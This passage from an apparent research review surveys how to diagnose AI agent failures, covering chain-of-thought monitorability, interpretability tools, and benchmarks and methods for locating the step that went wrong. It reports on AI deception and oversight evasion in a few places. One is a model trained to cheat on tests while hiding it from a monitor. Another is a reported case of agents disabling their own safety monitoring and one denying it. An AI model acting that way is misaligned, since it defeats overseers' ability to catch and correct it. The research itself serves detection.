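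In a further edit, the researchers changed only the sentences about whether the file was locked, and the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of its reasoning rather than the fact that supposedly supported it, so such text could mislead someone who uses it to find a fault. By analogy, changing "42 days" to "12 days" in the shop agent's reasoning might have no effect, while changing "so I will issue the refund" might stop the payment.

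These models have only eight or nine billion parameters, and the larger one responded much less to swapped reasoning once a lock had changed. The result is also compatible with the hint experiments, because an agent can act on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the cue that led to it. Swapping the reasoning shows how the text affects the action, but not why the model produced the text.

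### When a task forces reasoning into the text

There is a good argument that some reasoning is hard for a model to leave out of its written text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Results from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes something down and reads it back in another pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must go through the written text. They add that people can usually understand this text because the models learned to write from human language.

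Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 with hints that a model could use only after a calculation. Dhoot and colleagues repeated this on their eleven models. Their simple hint had given the answer away, but the complex one gave a rule for computing it. For most models, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but almost always wrote that it was doing so. The experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't work out these hints without writing out their reasoning, or were less inclined to follow them once they had to reason openly.

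How much protection this gives depends on the model. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. Counting the days between two dates and comparing the result with 30 is easier than that multiplication, so the argument offers little protection in the refund case. It is more useful for long tasks, such as tracing a fault through a large program.

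Models also write out much of the reasoning that they could do without writing. Dhoot and colleagues tested five kinds of complex hint, and no model silently followed any kind more than 30% of the time, even when it could decode the hint without writing. Since models don't have to write this reasoning out, they could stop doing so under a different training method.

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue for preserving this evidence while it exists. They recommend that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Rewarding chains of thought for being short or looking harmless could make them less informative, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing it out. Ordinary training on outcomes may also make chains of thought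 less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

Training can also work in the other direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for chains of thought $Z$ that carry information about its output $O$ beyond what the prompt $X$ already reveals. The quantity is the conditional mutual information,

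$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. It is zero if reading the chain of thought does not help anyone predict the output.

They tried this on a small model that they had first trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor went from catching 1.4% of the cheats to catching 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. But the training can also change what the model does instead of exposing it, so better stated reasoning afterward does not necessarily explain the earlier failures.

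### Explanations after the event

On 15 April the manager might ask the agent why it paid. The answer would be a different kind of evidence from a chain of thought. The model wrote its reasoning before the payment, so that text could have influenced the action, but an explanation written the next day could not have. To produce that explanation, the model reads whatever record the harness supplies and writes a likely continuation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models generate such explanations by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how they made the original decision.

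Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether a model has inside knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's responses. One version of each model learned from experiments on itself, and a separate version learned from experiments on the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Larger models might have inside knowledge that these two lack, but this study provides no evidence that an agent's account of itself is better informed than an account by another model with the same records.

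An agent's account can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and that one later denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation, and Zorz reported in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) that the cause is unknown.

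### Reading the model's activations

Interpretability researchers try to bypass the model's own account by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn these numbers into sentences by training two language models together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both models get a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. This favours descriptions that preserve information, but nobody checks whether each sentence is true.

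The researchers applied the tool to a model that had called a calculator, received a wrong result, and reported the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Someone reading the trace might suspect that the model had misread the result. The descriptions of its activations indicated instead that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem and used that answer in place of the calculator's. Presenting calculator results more clearly would not help with a model that reads them correctly and overrides them.

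Karvonen and colleagues question how much the activations contributed. They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predated the research, and asked for the five most likely causes. Both models ranked the correct cause first in all ten attempts. The activations may have supported this explanation, but an engineer could have thought of it without them.

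Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help to choose between explanations. They collected thousands of cases in which a model had behaved unexpectedly, and measured which changes to the prompt altered the behaviour in each case. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of those changes, from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one had caused the other.

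The same kinds of tools have worked better on models that researchers had trained to hide an odd habit or a secret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary failure is usually something in the prompt, like the sales team's note, so finding that concept in the activations shows only that the model has processed it. The experiment did not cover methods that alter activations and observe the effect, and those methods might do better.

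In another of their cases, a model invented a file name for a tool call when the user had not supplied a file. The operator had instructed it to reply with the call and "NO other text". When the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. They found the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again, without reading its reasoning or its activations.

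## When the action is wrong, did the agent misread the facts or choose badly?

The shop's manager could give the model the same prompt it had on 14 April, but replace the request for an action with a factual question, such as how many days have passed since delivery. If the model answers "12", it has probably misread the record, and a clearer record might help. If it answers "42" but still requests the refund whenever it has to act, clearer dates will change little. The manager can check the answer against the courier's receipt, but can't do the same with the agent's explanation of why it paid.

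An agent misreads when it gets a fact established by its context wrong, such as the delivery date. It misjudges when it has the facts right but picks the wrong action. Li and colleagues ran a large experiment to tell these faults apart.

### Asking for the facts and the action separately

Each of their test cases stops a run just before the agent has to act. The model receives the goal, the actions so far and their results, any rules that apply, and the full list of available actions, and it picks one. It also answers probes, which are factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action worked, what the agent is holding, or whether the policy permits a certain tool call. The model answers each question separately, so its answer to a probe cannot help it choose the action.

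The true answers come from the simulator or database behind each case. A program also computes which actions are right given what the agent has seen so far, and sometimes more than one action is right.

The benchmark has 19,663 such states with both kinds of question. About 70% come from three text simulators, in which an agent does household chores, moves around a grid or cooks. Most of the others are airline and shop cases from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The researchers tested seventeen fast systems: fourteen decision models and three ordinary language models that had to score the options without writing anything. They used GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, as a reference.

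Each state has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model answered every probe correctly and whether it chose a right action.

| Probes | Action | In the refund case | Jev | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | Answers "42 days" and refuses | 66.0% | 84.4% |
| All right | Wrong | Answers "42 days" and pays | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| At least one wrong | Right | Answers "70 days" and refuses | 10.4% | 4.0% |
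| At least one wrong | Wrong | Answers "12 days" and pays | 6.4% | 1.7% |

None of these outcomes proves its obvious explanation. A model that answers "12 days" and pays might also have paid if it had read the figure as 42. If it answers "42 days" and pays, it might have misread something else that no probe covered.

### When a correct answer rules out misreading

Li and colleagues give a condition under which the probes cover everything the decision needs, and anyone can check it without running a model. Keep the goal and the rules fixed, and gather all the states in which the correct answers to the probes are the same. Call this group $S$, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in state $s$. The probes are sufficient for the group if

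$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that at least one action is right in every state in the group. Someone who knew only the rules and the probe answers could then act correctly. A model that gives those answers and still acts wrongly has failed to use what it read.

Suppose the shop's only rule is that refunds end 30 days after delivery, and the only probe is the question "How many days have passed since delivery?" If the answer is "42", the model should refuse the refund, whatever the buyer ordered. The probe is sufficient because its answer determines the right action, so a model that answers "42" and still issues the refund has chosen badly.

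Now suppose the shop also refunds faulty goods for a full year. One buyer received her headphones 42 days ago and has changed her mind. Another received his on the same day, and they have stopped working. The correct answer to the probe is "42" for both, but the shop should refund only him. If the model answers "42" and refunds her, it may have misread her message as reporting a fault. The manager would need another probe, asking whether the goods are faulty, before blaming the decision.

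The check has to cover all the states in the group together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a refund or a replacement is right in one state, a replacement or store credit in another, and store credit or a refund in a third. Every pair of states has a right action in common, but no action is right in all three.

A program can run the check in a small simulated world by listing every state, but nobody can list every state of a real shop, and failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The probes in the main benchmark test whether the agent read the facts correctly. Those facts do not generally determine the right action, so the benchmark's results can suggest misjudgment but not establish it.

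### Most wrong actions follow correct answers

In the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the model had answered every probe correctly.

| System | Right action | All probes right | Share of errors with all probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Eikos-27B | 79.5% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% |
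| Clef | 77.7% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Jev | 76.3% | 83.3% | 73.1% |

The last column looks less striking next to the one before it. Jev answered every probe correctly in 83% of states, so if misreading had no effect on its choices, about 83% of its errors would fall in those states, but 73% do. Misreading does matter, since Jev chose wrongly in 21% of the states it read correctly and in 38% of the others. But it misread too rarely for better reading to help much. If Jev read every state correctly and chose as well in all of them as it now does in those it reads correctly, its accuracy would rise only from 76.3% to 79.2%.

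The fourteen fast systems that were right more than half the time also all failed on the same 141 states after answering every probe correctly, when we would expect no such states by chance. These states may require harder decisions, they may depend on a fact that the probes omit, or the answer key may be wrong. GPT-6.1 chose a right action in 40% of them.

Li and colleagues found mistakes in the key. In the household simulator, a countertop and a coffee machine can share one location, but the key recorded only one of them, so in 303 states it named a different object from the one in the text. The strong systems they checked almost always gave the answer in the text, so their correct readings were wrongly marked as misreadings. When the researchers removed the affected records, the share of Jev's household errors that followed correct reading rose from 66% to 71%, which means the mistakes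 had made the headline figure too low.

The key also marked some acceptable actions as wrong, which inflates the number of errors. The researchers used the simulators to work out the full consequences of each action marked wrong. When GPT-6.1 had read the facts correctly but was marked wrong for its action, that action was as good as any other in 34% of cases in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. In the customer-service cases, most of its errors came from caution. It wrote to the customer again or rechecked the record when the key's answer was to make the change, though a shop manager might prefer an agent that checks once more before paying.

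Error counts also don't show how serious the errors were. In the cooking game, the fast systems made fewer errors after misreading the facts than after reading them correctly, but 20% of the errors after a misreading made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of the others. In the household simulator, almost every error was recoverable, and those that followed a misreading were no more serious than the rest.

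A smaller test on customer-service records gives clearer evidence of misjudgment. The researchers changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different tool call. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every probe about the changed records correctly, but switched to a different call in only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen) of the 83 matched cases. Eikos switched in 72%. A similar agent in the shop might still pay after correctly reporting that a delivery date had changed from 3 April to 3 March.

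### Cases where the facts settle the action

To rule out missing facts, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states that meet the sufficiency condition. Half involve a home robot, and half involve a support agent with a refund policy. Each state has four rules in a fixed order and a default action, and the model must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The history establishes eight facts. The rules depend on four, and the other four are distractions that make some other action tempting. The researchers checked every combination of the four relevant facts and confirmed that each leaves exactly one right action.

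A short list for the invented shop could look like this:

1. If the bank has already reversed the payment, close the case.
2. If the goods arrived damaged, pay.
3. If more than 30 days have passed since delivery, refuse.
4. If the buyer has not sent the goods back, ask for them.

Suppose a model handling refund requests must follow the first rule in a list whose condition is true, and pay the refund if no rule applies. A buyer whose headphones arrived damaged 42 days ago should get the money under rule 2. If the model refuses, it has applied a later rule whose condition is also true, although rule 2 takes priority. If it sends a gift voucher because the record calls her a valued customer, it has acted on a true fact that no rule mentions.

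Jev answered the probes about the relevant facts almost perfectly. How well it acted depended on the form in which it received them.

| What Jev received | Right action |
|---|---|
| The history alone | 79.1% |
| The history plus the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The history plus its own earlier answers to the probes | 96.8% |
| The history plus the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| All eight facts without the history | 100% |

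When ordinary code applied the rules to Jev's own answers, the action was right in 99.6% of cases. Jev could therefore read the facts and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed to do both in one pass. The same amount of irrelevant text made Jev worse, so the improvement did not come from the extra text itself.

Jev made 251 errors when it worked from the history alone. In 125 it applied a later rule whose condition was also true, in 103 it acted on a distraction, and in 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the history raised its score by about 8 points, and so did removing the distractions, but only a summary of the facts in one place brought it close to a perfect score. Clef's main weakness was distractions, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points,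 to 92.4%. Both models read the facts correctly and chose wrongly, but they would need different repairs.

Some fast systems did not show this failure. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone, so answering without written reasoning does not by itself cause it.

GPT-6.1 had the opposite problem from Jev, since most of its errors involved misreading the facts. It chose correctly in 92.8% of cases when given the history and in every case when given only the facts. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had misread at least one of the four relevant facts, and in the other 26 it had all four right. Adding its own answers about the facts to the history barely helped, because they repeated the mistakes. It got only about 2.4% of the relevant facts wrong, but each decision depends on four of them, so if the mistakes were independent, about 9% of the states would contain at least one.

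This result weakens the headline finding for GPT-6.1. In the main benchmark, 85% of its errors followed a correct reading of the facts, but many of those "errors" were good actions. The figure was 30% where the probes were sufficient. The controlled test supports the headline finding for Jev, which had all the relevant facts right in 97–100% of its errors there.

### Knowing the opponent's move and not using it

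Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, found the same failure in a different setting. Jev played simple games in which each player picks one of three moves and a table shows what both will earn. A player can work out a rational opponent's move from the table, then the best reply to it. In 90 of the games, the move that earns most on average is not the best reply to a rational opponent.

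In a separate call, Jev predicted the opponent's move correctly in 90% of these games. When it had to choose its own move, it was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. Its choices were about as accurate when its prediction had been right (32%) as when it had been wrong (35%). Jev chose correctly 98% of the time when the input included the opponent's true move, and 94% of the time when it included Jev's own prediction instead.

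A model that answers a probe correctly can produce the fact when asked, but it may not have used that fact when it acted. One could describe Jev's failure as bad judgment, or as a failure to work out a fact that nobody had asked for. Li and colleagues do not choose between these descriptions, because they observe only inputs and answers and make no claim about the model's internal computation.

### When the missing piece is a plan

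The remedy that worked in the generated cases helped much less with household chores, which have no numbered list of rules. Li and colleagues took 644 states from the household simulator and added information to the request for an action. Without it, Jev chose correctly in 71.6% of the states. Adding the facts a planner would need, such as where the agent was and where it had last seen each object, raised this by 5.3 points. Stating the next sub-goal instead, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised it by 16.3 points. With both, Jev reached 92.9%.

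Jev correctly answered 99.7% of questions about which places the agent had visited, but it named the correct next sub-goal in only 66.8% of states. In 41% of its 183 errors, it got every fact right but the sub-goal wrong. In another 37%, it got both right but failed to pursue the sub-goal it had named.

Yang and colleagues give an example from the same simulator. The task is "put a clean butterknife in drawer", and the agent is holding an unwashed knife. Jev heads straight for the drawer instead of the sink. On tasks phrased this way, it made the right choice in 6% of the difficult steps and named the next sub-goal correctly in 33%. When the task read "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", those figures rose to 68% and 100%. Someone who saw the agent put away a dirty knife might suspect that it had not noticed the dirt, but the problem was the wording of the task.

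However, a sub-goal such as "go to the sink next" already contains most of the decision, whereas "the knife is dirty" only describes the situation. A large gain from adding the sub-goal shows that Jev needed help with planning, but little about where the planning went wrong. In the refund case, the boundary between reading and deciding is also a matter of convention. Finding "3 March" in the record is reading, and paying the refund is deciding. Working out that 42 days have passed, or that the order is therefore too old, could count as either, depending on which questions the manager asks.

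Stronger systems gained less from the sub-goal. It raised accuracy by about 6 points for Clef, Gemma and Qwen, and by almost nothing for GPT-6.1, which was already right in 95.3% of states. Extra facts could also lower accuracy. In states where the agent had seen one needed object but not another, giving Gemma a list of unvisited places led it to search instead of fetching the object it had seen, and its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

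### Agents that write down their reasoning

Most of the systems in these experiments produce no text, and Li and colleagues tested single decisions from recorded runs, not agents whose earlier choices affect the situations they face later. Other researchers have looked for the same split in agents that write out their reasoning and act over many steps. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls it the "knowing-doing gap". In a task where a model repeatedly chose among options with uncertain payoffs, 89% of its written calculations identified the right option, but it did not reliably choose that option.

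Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four language models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Problems such as a blocked port or a failing supplier were visible only through noisy weekly reports. Each week the model placed an order and wrote down its reasons, and another model checked whether those reasons named the real problem. The researchers scored the costs as

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{ref}}},$$

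where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a statistical program that sees the same reports as the model. A score of 0 matches the simple rule and a score of 1 matches the program.

All four models named 84–88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Noticing problems therefore did not account for the difference. But naming a problem is weak evidence of understanding it. The reference program knew the true odds of each disruption starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description. In one run, Claude named the port congestion correctly and then ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units in transit as available stock even though they were stuck behind the same congestion. Deb and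 Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but Claude may equally have misread when the stock would arrive. Each model also ran only once on each simulated history.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned a small reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, at points during its reasoning as it moved around a grid. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of those cases, its answers to six factual questions stayed correct throughout. In three other examples, the model reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. The researchers caution that such measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

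Asking a model about the facts can also make it look less informed than it is. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's card, from a model's activations. In four of five comparisons, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model failed to report something its activations contained. In that case, a manager who improved the record would be fixing the wrong thing.

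Agents that work from images may misread more often than agents that receive text. *SCOPE* (2026) attributes an average of 46.7% of a camera agent's errors to perception across several combinations of models. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested models that steer a simulated body, and the target was in view but unacknowledged in only 23% of their failures to find it. More often, the agent had not looked in the right place. How often agents misread rather than misjudge depends on the task as well as the model, so the percentages from these experiments can't be assumed to hold for a different agent or task.

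The manager can run the same kind of test on the shop's own agent, asking each question several times because a language model's answers vary. The test requires the exact prompt the model had on 14 April. If the logging software discarded that prompt, the manager can only test the model with a reconstruction, which may lack the detail that led to the payment.

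## Can the record of a failed run show which step went wrong?

Asking the model factual questions about a step helps only once someone knows which step to examine. This was easy in the refund case because the run had three steps and only one requested money. An agent that repairs software or researches a question may take a hundred steps before it gives a wrong answer. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can fail silently and carry on. Researchers call the search for the responsible step or component "failure attribution".

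### The decisive error

Suppose another buyer has ordered two identical pairs of headphones from the shop. One pair arrived on 3 March and the other on 2 April. On 14 April she asks to return the second pair, 12 days after it arrived, so the shop should refund her.

| Step | The agent observes | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to return "the second pair" | Looks up her purchases |
| 2 | Two orders for headphones, delivered on 2 April and 3 March | Opens the March order |
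| 3 | A delivery date 42 days ago | Refuses the refund |
| 4 | Her reply that the parcel came 12 days ago | Asks for the courier's receipt |
| 5 | A receipt dated 2 April | Reports the mismatch to the fraud team |

The agent's mistake was opening the March order in step 2. Steps 3 to 5 were reasonable responses to that order. The agent applied the 30-day rule correctly, asked for evidence and noticed that the evidence contradicted the order. Someone skimming this record would probably blame step 5 instead, because that is where the agent reported an honest customer for fraud.

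The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, write this as a formula. Let $\Omega(\sigma)$ be 1 if a run $\sigma$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $R(\sigma, t, a'_t)$ be the run that results from keeping everything before step $t$, replacing the action $a_t$ with a correct action $a'_t$, and letting the agent continue from there. In a failed run, the decisive error is at step

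$$t^* = \min\{\,t : a_t \text{ is a mistake and } \Omega(R(\sigma, t, a'_t)) = 1\,\}.$$

The minimum is needed because several steps can pass the test. At steps 3, 4 and 5, the agent could have gone back to the list of purchases and found the April order, so a better action at any of them would also have prevented the failure. The condition that $a_t$ is a mistake excludes harmless steps that a cleverer agent could have improved. In step 1, for example, the agent could have found the right order by asking the buyer for her order number, but looking up her purchases was not wrong.

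Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If the fraud team closes the case for good, that is step 5, since the agent could have recovered at any point before it. They also assign the failure to a checker that should have caught a mistake and did not. In the original refund case, the step at fault is the agent's request for $180 under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the clerk's approval under Chen and colleagues'. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened in a run and still name different steps. Which definition is more useful depends on whether the shop wants to prevent the mistake or catch it in time.

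### Asking a model to read the log

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents. The teams were answering questions that required web searches, reading documents and calculation. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team, and none of these runs has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with fixed roles. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Magentic-One runs average 52 steps and reach 130. Human experts read the log of each run and named one responsible agent and one decisive step.

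The benchmark's makers tried three ways of getting a language model to do the same job. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged decisive. In the third, it chose which half of the log contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Halving needs only seven answers for a log of 128 steps, but a wrong answer permanently discards the half that contains the error. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

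Chen and colleagues report that, in the original results, a model that read the logs named the right agent in 51–54% of runs but the right step in only about 13%. Part of the gap exists because a run usually has more steps than agents. A random guess would be right 25% of the time among four agents but only 2% of the time among 50 steps. An agent may also act many times in a run, so a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent.

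Those scores are out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the three methods again on all 184 runs with a newer model, GLM-5.2, and compared them with its own method, which traces how each step uses the results of earlier ones.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
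| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA found the exact step about three times as often as a model that read the whole log at once, and it also did better than the four other recent methods in the comparison. But if an engineer only needs to know roughly where to look, reading the whole log works nearly as well, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it worked better. The last column makes every method look more precise than it is, because a window of three steps on either side can cover seven steps of a ten-step run. In runs of 33 steps or more, where engineers most need help, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

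Some logs are too long for a model to read at once. *SAFARI* gives the diagnosing model tools for searching the log and a memory for storing what it finds.

### What the log leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. A similar log of the headphones run would contain the call that opened the March order but not the list of purchases the agent had just seen. Without that list, a reader could not tell whether the agent chose the wrong order or a fault in the lookup tool had dropped the April order, leaving only the March one to open. Chen and colleagues judge that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, the agents' outputs alone are not enough to attribute the failure reliably.

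They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, to fill this gap. It has 220 failed runs from three systems. For each step, the trace includes the full text the model received, its reply, and any tool results. Each run also comes with the agents' setup and software for rerunning them. To see how much the extra information helps, the researchers had a diagnosing agent work from the same runs with parts of the trace removed.

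| What the diagnosing agent could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces nearly doubled how often the diagnosing agent identified the faulty step, but only to 30.3%. Letting it rerun parts of the system to check its suspicions raised the rate to just 33.3%. Full traces helped less with identifying the faulty component, perhaps because an agent's role is often clear from what it writes.

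These figures come from tests in which the diagnosing agent knew the correct answer to the task. When it had the full trace but not the answer, it identified the faulty step in 26.1% of runs. A shop often doesn't have the answer either. It may learn that a customer is unhappy without knowing what the agent should have done.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in some systems. In Magentic-One's runs, the diagnosis was right for 8% of the failures that began in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task poorly, often has no visible effect until much later. A late mistake tends to leave direct evidence, such as a failed tool call.

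### Training a model on corrected runs

A model could learn to find decisive errors from labelled examples, but labelling them by hand is slow. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert needs about 31 minutes to label one run by a hand-built team of agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore automated the labelling.

For failed runs, the researchers gave a language model the log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, the model proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the software reran the agents from that point. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. For successful runs, the researchers spoiled one action and reran the rest. If the run then failed, they labelled the spoiled step the decisive error. The two procedures produced more than 2,000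 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the model for naming the right agent and the right step.

Labels made this way have been tested, unlike an expert's opinion, but they still have weaknesses. The correcting model has access to the answer, so it may help the agents more than it should, even though it is instructed to fix only the local mistake. A rerun can also succeed by luck. If the agents would succeed in 30% of reruns without any help, five useless corrections have an 83% chance of being followed by at least one success, since $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. Because the search stops at the first success, lucky reruns tend to put the label on too early a step.

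### Following an error through the run

Rafi and colleagues try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that only passed it on. In their method, FALAT, a language model first describes how the task should have gone, based on the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It does not read the steps in between, because a run can remain consistent after an early mistake, and a model that reads it from the start may adopt the agents' false assumption.

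The model then picks out suspicious steps and labels the relation between each pair. In the headphones run, the refusal in step 3 would be a "follow-up" to step 2, because it builds on the order the agent had opened, so the model would blame step 2 instead. If the agent had checked the list again in step 4 and switched to the April order, that would count as a "correction", and step 2 would no longer be a suspect. A "dead end" is a step whose result no later step uses. For up to three remaining suspects, the model judges whether fixing the step would have led to the right answer. It then compares its choice with the two steps on either side. All of this is the model's judgment, and nobody reruns the agents.

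Rafi and colleagues compare FALAT with AgenTracer and a general model on the same Who&When runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each found the exact step that went wrong.

| Method | Short runs (126) | Long runs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |

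Special training made a small model about as good at this task as a much larger general one. Following dependencies helped more, at least on the long runs. Over all 184 runs, FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 was correct about 40% of the time and DeFA 52.7%, though they used different language models.

Deng and colleagues give an example of what a map of dependencies can reveal. A team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12 one agent fetched a ranking, at step 16 another compared the lists, and at step 19 the team answered "five", when the correct answer was six. The ranking from step 12 had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the comparison left it out and used the film in eleventh place instead. Since the ranking was right, the decisive error was the comparison at step 16.

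They also tested whether the links between steps matter or whether a good list of suspects is enough. When they kept the same suspects but removed the links and their explanations from the final judgment, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

### Finding the step without step labels

Knowing that a run failed is much easier than knowing where it went wrong, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues start from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Their method, SOAP, relies on most steps being ordinary even in a failed run, so an error should look unusual.

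A language model reads each run, and the researchers turn its activations for each step into a list of numbers, $v_t$. They then look for directions along which these lists vary across all the steps in the collection. The strongest directions tend to capture formatting and style, and the weakest may be noise, so the method uses a band of directions chosen from the range. If $q(v_t)$ is the average squared size of $v_t$ along those directions, the step's score is

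$$S_t = \frac{1}{q(v_t) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A step that shares little with the usual pattern gets a high score.

The most unusual step may still be a late consequence of the error, like the report to the fraud team. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination". To correct for it, they measure how much attention the model pays to step $i$ when it reads a later step $t$. This gives a weight $w_{i,t}$, and each step receives a bonus from the later steps that depend on it:

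$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose that step 2, opening the March order, scores 3 and the fraud report scores 4. If the weighted average of the scores after step 2 is 2.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, step 2's score rises to about 4.6. The fraud report has no steps after it, so its score stays at 4 and step 2 now ranks above it.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP correctly identified the faulty step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. The best competing method reached 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. The researchers tested both on the same half of the benchmark, so these figures are not comparable with those for DeFA or FALAT. SOAP does use some labels, because the researchers chose its settings, such as $\gamma$ and the band of directions, using the answers for another fifth of the runs.

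The bonus for earlier steps accounts for much of the gain on short runs, where accuracy without it was 39.2%. On long runs it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 34.5%, a difference of less than one run in a test set of 29. The researchers also tried SOAP on TraceElephant but removed the recorded inputs, so their results don't show how well it works with full traces.

### Do models know more than they answer?

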